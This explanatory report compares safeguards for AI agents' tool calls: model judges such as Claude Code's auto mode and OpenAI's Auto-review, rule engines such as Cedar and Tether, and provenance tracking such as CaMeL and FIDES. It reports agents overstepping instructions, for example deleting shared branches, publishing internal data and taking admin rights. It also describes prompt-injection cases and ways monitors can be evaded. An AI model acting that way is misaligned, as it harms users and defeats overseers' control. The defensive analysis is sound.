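The strongest reason to use a model is that some rules depend on what a text means. Suppose the assistant drafts an email that reads, "She's in hospital until Friday, so use the key under the mat." A filter that looks for names, numbers and addresses would miss it, and one that blocks the word "hospital" would also block a plumber's invoice for work at a hospital. A language model can recognise that the sentence reveals both information about someone's health and a way into her house.

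Other rules depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may only have meant the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Either command would have been fine if the user had named the target, so the command alone isn't enough to determine whether to allow it.

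Ray used 123 pairs of cases to test whether judges can take this sort of context into account. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which had no authority to give it. A judge with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs. One with three billion did so in only 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in the rest. Some models can therefore use the source of an instruction, but a company can't assume that its own judge does.

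Judges can also handle cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's classifier stopped both. A programmer could write a rule against each action afterwards, but a judge can apply a general instruction about internal data to a website nobody had listed.

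Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model-based reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". It can apply rules about meaning but may not always reach the same decision.

### How human approval wears out

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, but supporters of automated judges argue that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier engineering account gave 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they give some requests more thought than others.

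Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both.

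Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. However, the testers had none of their own data at stake, and an engineer working on her own company's payment system might well block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

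Academic studies also suggest this, though their measures are weaker. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so knowing the risk didn't seem to help. The sample was not representative and the developers described their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

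*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies how people review code written by agents. The share of code from GitHub's Copilot that reviewers approved rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates rose by similar amounts for each agent. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but the comparison is too small to rule out an improvement in the code.

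Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. The email assistant's prompts would have the same weakness if they showed only the recipient and subject line.

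One way to reduce approval prompts is to stop asking about actions the user has usually approved. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Another way is to let users write policies in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. User-written policies blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or automated review by a model.

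### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to approving every action or turning the checks off. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported that it began as a research preview for Team plan customers. By November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The model that judges actions, which Anthropic calls a classifier, was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

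Only some actions reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular commands. It then lets through most read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, which users can usually inspect and undo later. The classifier judges nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests. Auto mode suspends rules that allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier.

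The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's prose, because an agent could argue that a dangerous action is safe. Claude Code also withholds tool results from the classifier, since web pages and files may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack.

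Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had clearly requested. Even with the chosen design, if the agent deletes a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

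The original design had two stages. A fast filter answered yes or no in a single token, a short unit of text, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the same model examined the same material again and reasoned step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
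|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned the checks off, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

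When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why, and the agent can look for a safer way to continue. An interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try once more instead of ending the task.

The current version lets organisations write their own rules in plain language. Anthropic divides these rules into hard denials, which the user cannot lift, and soft denials, which the user can lift by describing the exact action. A similar judge for the email assistant could treat sending personal data to unlisted recipients as a hard denial. Paying a new supplier could be a soft denial, which the user would lift by naming the supplier and the amount. A general request such as "sort out my bills" would not be enough.

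Users can also set limits during the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks later uploads until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier finds such limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. The email assistant's revocation rule would have the same problem if it existed only as a message from the user. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

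Anthropic published further tests in August. It hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to design attacks, and used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the protection came from the models.

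Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

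### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar judge for Codex in April 2026 and made its code open source, although the model it used, GPT-5.4 Thinking, is proprietary. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it based on the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

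In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

Trębacz and colleagues tested for false alarms on requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. That suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, though a few of the denials may have been correct if tired users had approved dangerous requests. The team measured misses mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. The prompt-injection figure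 fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, mainly because the reviewer rated some of those actions too minor to block.

These figures don't show whether OpenAI's judge is better than Anthropic's, because each company built its own tests. A judge's score can also change sharply from one test to another. DeAction, a judge for agents that operate a computer's screen, reportedly reached 84% accuracy on one benchmark, but *OSGuard* (2026) measured 58% for the same set-up on a new benchmark.

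Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review cannot guarantee security, and that testers misled it into approving commands without the user's consent. It also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

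## The case for a rule engine between the agent and its tools

Supporters of a rule engine want ordinary code outside the agent's model, rather than any model, to decide whether an action is acceptable. The model proposes a tool call, and the code allows or blocks it, always making the same decision for the same call in the same state.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model as an untrusted actor. AWS enforces limits at the point where other software calls the tools, and leaves the agent free to plan within those limits.

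AWS also explains why it prefers this to the alternatives. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty along with the flexibility that made a language model worth using. Requiring people to approve every step leads to fatigue. Prompt injection can defeat instructions in the prompt. Checks inside each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit when scattered across many tools. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* adds that separate teams implement such checks differently. If the email assistant could pay by bank transfer and by card, separate checks in the two tools might each allow 500 euros a day, while a central check could count both kinds of payment toward one limit.

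### The path of one tool call

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a gardener 100 euros. With a rule engine in place, the call goes through these steps:

1. The harness intercepts the model's proposal and sends it to the engine instead of the bank.
2. The engine converts the arguments to a standard form. It turns "€100.00" into the number 100 and the gardener's name into an account number, and it rejects the call if an argument is missing or the tool doesn't exist.
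3. The engine looks up which user the assistant is acting for and how much the gardener has already received that day.
4. It evaluates the rules against the call and this information.
5. It returns an outcome. It can allow the call, block it, ask a person, or replace it with a safer action, such as saving an email as a draft.
6. If the engine allows the call, the harness contacts the bank with exactly the arguments the engine checked.
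7. The harness logs the proposal, the decision and the result.

Without the conversion in step 2, two spellings of one account number would have separate totals. The information in step 3 has to come from a source the model can't write to. AWS gives the example of a shop that allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, so the model can't invent it. But because the quantity comes from the model's tool call, the rule can reject an order for 40 items but can't verify that the customer asked for 50.

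*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that follows this path. It gives each proposal an identifier that links the decision, execution and result in the log. Every call that runs must leave a record of its decision, start and end, in that order, so an auditor who finds a payment without an earlier decision knows something is wrong. After a refusal, Agentao tells the model not to attempt the same action by other means. The model may ignore that message, so the engine has to check the other means as well.

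### From a call to an outcome

Jin and colleagues write the decision as a mathematical function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T stands for the available tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the current state and P for the policy. PROMPT means that the harness refers the decision to a person. The function returns one of the three outcomes for any combination of the four inputs. The agent's explanation for the payment isn't an input.

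Each rule in the policy combines tests on the tool's name, the arguments and the state with an outcome. It applies only if the call passes all the tests. Agentao works through the policy in a fixed order:

- It denies calls that the harness always treats as unsafe.
- In read-only mode, it denies any call that could change something.
- It applies denials that the company has set for the current run.
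- It goes through the company's general rules, and the first rule that matches decides.
- It does the same with the rules of the current permission mode, for example one that allows file edits only within a project.
- If nothing has matched, it asks a person when the tool is marked as requiring confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

Checking specific bans first prevents a broad permission from overriding them. The order of the general rules can still change the result. If a rule that allows transfers to approved suppliers comes before one that denies transfers above 500 euros, a 600-euro transfer to an approved supplier goes through.

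One of Jin and colleagues' examples also shows how a deterministic rule can still depend on the model's judgement. In a customer support system, the harness sends a reply automatically if its "confidence" is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number as an argument. A model following an injected instruction could enter 0.95, and the rule, working as written, would allow the reply. The check would be stronger if it used something the model doesn't control, such as whether the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket.

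### The same limit in four rule languages

A simple limit on the size of a single transfer shows how the rule languages differ. In *AgentSpec*, a rule consists of an event that triggers it, one or more conditions, and an enforcement step. To stop transfers above 500 euros, a company could write:

```
rule @large_transfer
trigger Transfer
check amount_over_500
enforce stop
end
```

The condition "amount_over_500" names a small Python function that a programmer has to supply, so an auditor needs to read that function as well as the rule. Instead of stopping the agent, the rule could prompt the user, run a predefined action, or require the model to evaluate itself. The last option leaves the decision to the model.

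Progent defines an agent's privileges as the set of tool calls it may currently make. Its rules are conditions on tool names and arguments, so a rule could let the assistant call "transfer" when the amount is at most 500. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActGov* that when someone changes a policy, Progent uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to determine whether the new set of permitted calls is narrower or wider. A company could accept a narrower set automatically and send a wider one to the finance manager.

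Cedar is a general language for access rules that Amazon developed and released as open source. The limit could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Transfer", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and the "resource" is what they want to use. Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, is also for general use. A Rego version could be:

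```
default allow := false
allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

The AgentSpec rule describes what to stop, and any action that matches no rule goes ahead, while the Cedar and Rego rules describe what to permit, and the engine refuses everything else. If the company later gives the assistant a tool for buying gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it, AgentSpec allows the purchase and the other two block it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

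Cedar is deliberately limited. It has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so evaluation always finishes. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it, whatever their order. Because of these limits, a program can also translate the rules into logical formulas and check them before anyone uses them. AWS shows that this analysis can find a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one requiring a customer to be both gold and platinum, or a rule that permits everything because someone wrote "at least 100 or less than 100".

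The analysis is probably most useful when someone edits a rule. In another of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An employee adds a condition to the exception so that it covers only orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. The analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. However, it can't detect that a rule differs from what the company intended. If the finance manager types 500 instead of 50, the rule is still logically sound.

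### Amazon's and Microsoft's products

AgentCore Policy, Amazon's rule engine for agents, applies Cedar rules at a gateway between agents and their tools. Once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also hides a tool from the agent if the rules would deny every call to it. If the user has revoked the agent's access to email, for example, the agent doesn't waste steps trying to send any. The rules apply only to calls routed through the gateway.

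Administrators can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language and have a language model translate them. One automatic check then confirms that the translated rules refer to real tools and arguments, and another runs the logical analysis. The model helps write the policy but takes no part in applying it. An administrator still has to read the translated rules, because a rule with the wrong limit passes both checks.

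Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, a simple format for structured text. The documentation page *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* recommends YAML for simple lists of allowed and denied actions, Rego for complex logic, and Cedar when a company wants formal verification. The page reports a median time of 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate a single rule, which is negligible next to a model's response time. The toolkit also links its log entries cryptographically, so nobody can alter an old entry undetected.

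According to the same page, the engine let no policy violations through in the reported benchmarks. This shows that the engine applies its rules consistently, but not that a company has written the right ones. The toolkit also runs as part of the agent's Python software rather than in the operating system, and its documentation recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. An agent that can run its own code in the same process may be able to interfere with the engine, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

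### A daily cap needs memory

A limit on each transfer needs only the current call, but a daily cap also depends on earlier ones. Suppose the assistant proposes three transfers to the same supplier on one day, and the cap is 500 euros:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | Allow | 450 |
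| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block | 450 |

The assistant could still send the supplier 50 euros that day.

Cedar alone can't enforce a cap on total transfers, because it gives the same answer to identical requests no matter how much the agent has already transferred. Another program has to store the total and supply it to Cedar. *AgentSpec* passes the agent's earlier steps to the functions that check a rule's conditions, so a programmer could add up the transfers there. A total that spans several conversations would still need separate storage.

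Amazon has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules about sequences of actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes four operations on the history of tool calls. A rule can depend on whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values it involved, or what the values add up to. The software computes the result from the history and passes it to Cedar as extra information, and Cedar then decides as usual.

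Rules that use the history can take longer to evaluate as it grows, and Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them. A company could therefore check its limit on single transfers by logical analysis but would have to rely on testing for the daily cap. Dogwood also can't yet tie a period to the clock, so a rule can cover the past 24 hours but not a calendar day. If the company's policy refers to calendar days, the finance manager would have to approve the change to a rolling 24-hour period.

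The history has to be trustworthy. According to InfoQ, the conditions in Dogwood's documentation include reliable timestamps, proof that each event is genuine, and storage that survives a crash. If a restart erased the record, the assistant could spend the whole cap again. AWS offers the public version of the interpreter only for testing, though AgentCore Policy already supports the language.

### Counting before the money moves

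The engine also has to update the total at the right moment. Agents often make several tool calls at once, and a rule that works for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent makes three transfers of $2,000 at the same time under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, because the bank hasn't answered yet. If it adds up requested transfers, it blocks the third.

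Agentao's published procedure has the same weakness. When a model's response contains several tool calls, the harness decides on all of them before it runs any, and it updates the state only after they have run. If the assistant proposed the transfers of 200, 250 and 100 euros in one response, a cap that relied on this state would check each transfer against a running total of zero, so all three would pass and the supplier would receive 550 euros.

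Payment systems usually solve this by reserving the amount first. The engine checks the total and adds the proposed amount in a single operation that no other call can interrupt, and only then contacts the bank. It therefore reserves 200 euros, then another 250, and refuses the 100 even if the bank hasn't processed anything yet. If the bank rejects a transfer, the engine releases the reserved amount. If the bank doesn't answer, the engine should keep the reservation until someone has checked the account, because the payment may have gone through.

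### Typed tools and shell commands

Rules on transfer(recipient, amount) can be exact because the tool does only one thing and its arguments are typed, meaning each has a fixed name and kind of value. Coding agents usually have a much more general tool, a shell, which runs any command on a computer. The engine receives the command as a string of text. If the email assistant had a shell and access to the bank, it could make a transfer by running a script called pay.py, and the command would contain neither the amount nor the recipient.

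A rule engine can check an agent's code before it runs. *AgentSpec* tested this on a coding agent, using rules that checked Python programs for signs of danger, such as a command to delete files or a request to a website not on an approved list. In one category, the rules flagged all 24 of the agent's programs because they unpacked stored Python objects, which can execute hidden code, but a manual review found all 24 harmless. Checking the text of a program can also miss real dangers, because the program can assemble a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces.

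*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example that rules that check only a command's text could not handle. An agent may read a confidential inventory but must not send it to an outside website. It uploads a harmless report to the site, then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The engine should allow the first upload and block the second, although the two commands are identical.

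Their system, Tether, runs a command in isolation to find out what it does. The command works on a temporary layer above the real files, and a proxy holds back any network requests. Tether records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network. It translates these into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both. In the example, the copy marks the report as sensitive, so the second upload fails.

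System calls don't show exactly how a program uses what it reads. If a script opens one file and then writes to another, Tether assumes that information passed between them. This assumption avoids missing leaks but causes false alarms. For instance, a search through the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then blocks later actions even if the agent never uses the contents of those files.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded sessions from two sets of coding and system administration tasks. They also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions. In one version, they gave its judge Tether's policy as text:

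| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only sessions whose actions Tether could trace. It excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, although Tether can block such activity entirely. The researchers also estimate that judging 28.2% of sessions in one set and 22.1% in the other requires understanding the content. For example, an agent allowed to edit a program can add a harmful line without breaking any rule about files or networks. The researchers also refined their policy by testing it on sessions from these benchmarks, so it may do less well on new tasks. Even so, the comparison suggests that giving a judge precise rules doesn't ensure that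 it applies them reliably. Auto mode missed attacks hidden in scripts and sometimes allowed connections that the policy prohibited.

Sistla and colleagues proved mathematical guarantees about Tether's rules, for instance that no permitted sequence of actions can send secret data to an outside computer. But the proofs assume that Tether translates system calls correctly, and only testing supports that assumption. When the researchers had another model attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because Tether didn't recognise hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded, though the test covered only ten tasks.

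Amazon has tried a compromise between typed tools and a full shell. Kiteworks' *Runtime Policy Enforcement for Agentic AI Systems* describes Rex, which Amazon released in May 2026. Agents write scripts in a small language that has no direct access to the operating system. To read a file or start a program, a script has to call a function that Rex provides, and a Cedar policy checks each call before it takes effect. The agent can still combine steps in ways nobody planned, but the engine doesn't have to predict the effects of a shell command from its text.

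The email assistant doesn't need a shell or a scripting language. If its only tools are send_email and transfer, the engine has all the information it needs to enforce the cap and the approved list, which leaves only the rule on personal data to address.

### A model that supplies facts but doesn't decide

Zhang and colleagues designed ActGov to handle rules that depend partly on meaning. A model answers narrow questions about a proposed action by choosing from a fixed list, and code then applies the rules to those answers. For the assistant's payments, one question might be whether the account number came from the user or from an email. A rule would block the transfer if the answer was "email" and the supplier wasn't on an approved list.

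ActGov uses three levels of facts. Code reads first-level facts, such as whether an approval is still outstanding, directly from the tool call or the system's records. The model supplies second-level facts, which require understanding language. Code combines facts from both levels to derive the third, such as whether the actual recipient matches the one the user intended. An action goes ahead only if it falls within the permissions for the user's task and breaks no other rule.

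Before deployment, a language model proposes the rules, and a solver looks for any combination of facts in which they would permit something that a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, ActGov revises the rules and repeats the check. In the main experiments, people also reviewed the rules. No model can change the final rules while the agent is running.

In tests on two benchmarks of prompt injection, attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time with ActGov, compared with 3.1% to 11.1% without a defence. Agents using ActGov also completed fewer legitimate tasks in most tests. The attack success rates were already low without a defence, which left limited room for improvement, but ActGov reduced them with all four models that Zhang and colleagues tried.

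The solver guarantees only that the rules are applied correctly to the facts the model reports. If the model wrongly reports that an account number came from the user, the code will allow the payment every time. An attacker might cause that error by writing an email that reads like a message from the user. Mistakes are still easier to find with ActGov than with a judge, because a reviewer can use the log to find which answer was wrong. For the personal-data rule, the model would report whether the draft contains a home address and code would check the recipient, so any address the model overlooked would still be sent.

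### When the engine itself fails

A rule engine can crash, lose contact with the database that stores the totals, or take too long to answer. The company has to decide in advance whether the engine will then block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

If the engine allowed every transfer when it was overloaded, an attacker could try to overload it. Failing closed, which means denying actions the engine can't evaluate, removes that incentive. But after an outage that stops every payment, staff may want to switch the engine off. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action after any error in evaluation, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* advises companies to accept this and test their rules thoroughly before deployment.

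A rule engine's actual procedure can differ from its stated design. Jin and colleagues write that Agentao fails closed when a call is malformed, the tool is unknown or the agent's authority is ambiguous. Yet their decision procedure allows any call that matches no rule, unless the tool is marked as requiring confirmation. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to mark it, the agent can use it without a check in any mode whose rules don't mention it. A company can find such a gap by sending the engine a call to a tool that no rule mentions and seeing whether the engine allows it.

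Time limits need the same attention. In the Tether experiment, Sistla and colleagues counted a session as allowed if the engine ran out of time. This had almost no effect on their results, because only one attack timed out and Tether had already blocked it. In a live system, an agent might be able to deliberately cause a timeout by proposing a very slow command.

Asking a person is a possible compromise only if someone is available. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that compiles a report every night, unattended. Its operator has to set the permissions beforehand, and if the agent can't finish, the program reports the failure so that staff can deal with it later.

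A company can also choose a different response to an outage for each tool. The email assistant could continue to read messages and save drafts, since neither sends anything out. It wouldn't transfer money or send emails, because nothing would check them. If the plumber's invoice was due that day, the user could still pay it herself through the bank's website.

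## The case for tracking where data came from

A call to send_email(to, body) can be harmless or a leak, and often nothing in the call shows which. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send her bank statement to her new accountant, and the assistant takes the address from an email. If a fraudster wrote that email, the statement goes to the fraudster, at an address that looks as plausible as the accountant's. A rule engine could allow only approved addresses, but that would also block the new accountant, whose address isn't on the list. Supporters of provenance tracking conclude that the check must depend on where the address came from and who may see the statement.

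In information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, software labels each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity. It carries the labels along whenever it copies or combines the data, and checks them before an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of untrusted data as well as from the content of an action.

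### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, in 2025. It builds on a design by Simon Willison in which one model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works:

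1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that specifies the tool calls and how data passes between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the result of each tool call in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
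4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against the policy for that tool, and makes the call only if the policy allows it.

CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tickets, they only describe a value. The interpreter uses that description to decide where the value may go.

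Because the planning model receives only trusted text, an injected instruction can't add a step to the program. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's steps run. For example, if the user asks for a reminder about any overdue invoice, the date on an invoice determines whether the program sends a reminder.

### An address from the meeting notes

Suppose the user writes, "Email the renovation quote to the architect. Her address is in Monday's meeting notes." The planning model might produce this program:

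```
notes = read_file("meeting notes, Monday")
address = ask_quarantined("What is the architect's address?", notes)
quote = read_file("renovation quote")
send_email(to=address, body=quote)
```

Several people can edit the notes, and one of them has added a line telling AI assistants to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. The quarantined model reads this line and may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that opens the bank statements.

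A cleverer attacker replaces the architect's address with his own. The quarantined model then returns the false address, and the program runs exactly as planned. Willison's separation of the two models would not stop this email, which is why CaMeL adds labels, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. When the program reaches send_email, the values might have these labels:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
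|---|---|---|
| notes | A shared file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| quote | The user's own files | The user and the architect |

If the policy allows private data to go only to its permitted readers, the interpreter checks whether the address belongs to one of the quote's permitted readers. The attacker's address doesn't, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, works through a similar case in which an address taken from an email keeps its untrusted label up to the policy check.

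The architect's real address passes only if the system already has it on record as hers. If she is a new contact, the interpreter stops the legitimate email too, and the user has to confirm the address. A public brochure could go to either address because this policy protects only private data.

### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Microsoft's FIDES gives each value two labels, one for integrity and one for secrecy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the integrity label as either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The secrecy label can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the value. When the system combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Costa and colleagues write this operation, called a join, as ⊔:

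T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The second line means that only people who may read both values may read the result. If the assistant summarises a bank statement and the plumber's email together, the labels could combine like this:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Trusted | User, accountant |
| Plumber's email | Untrusted | User, plumber |
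| Summary of both | Untrusted | User |

FIDES can apply two policies to these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a transfer, only if it depends entirely on trusted data. The secrecy policy allows a call to send information out only if every recipient may read that information. The secrecy policy doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself. An attacker could still make the assistant send an unwanted email, but only to people who are allowed to see its contents.

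CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before any tool runs, while the planning model in FIDES proposes one call at a time and FIDES hides untrusted results in variables. The model may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks later transfers. It can instead have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy can allow the planning model to act on that answer because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction, though an attacker could still cause the wrong answer.

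The guarantees have limits. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can observe the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer secrets from it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times, which reveals the number to anyone with the site's access logs. Labels also don't ensure that an answer is correct. Hidden text in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the assistant would still send that summary to the right person.

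### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark from a team that Debenedetti also led. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, with 70 tools in all. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as obtaining a security code by email. Researchers plant an instruction in a message, file or web page that the agent will read during a user task. They measure how many user tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

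*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites a task completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, up from the 67% that Tallam and Miller cited in 2025. How much CaMeL reduces task completion compared with an unprotected agent depends on the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

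Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, which they ran with and without label checks. All three setups used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks, counted after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring errors.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
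| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

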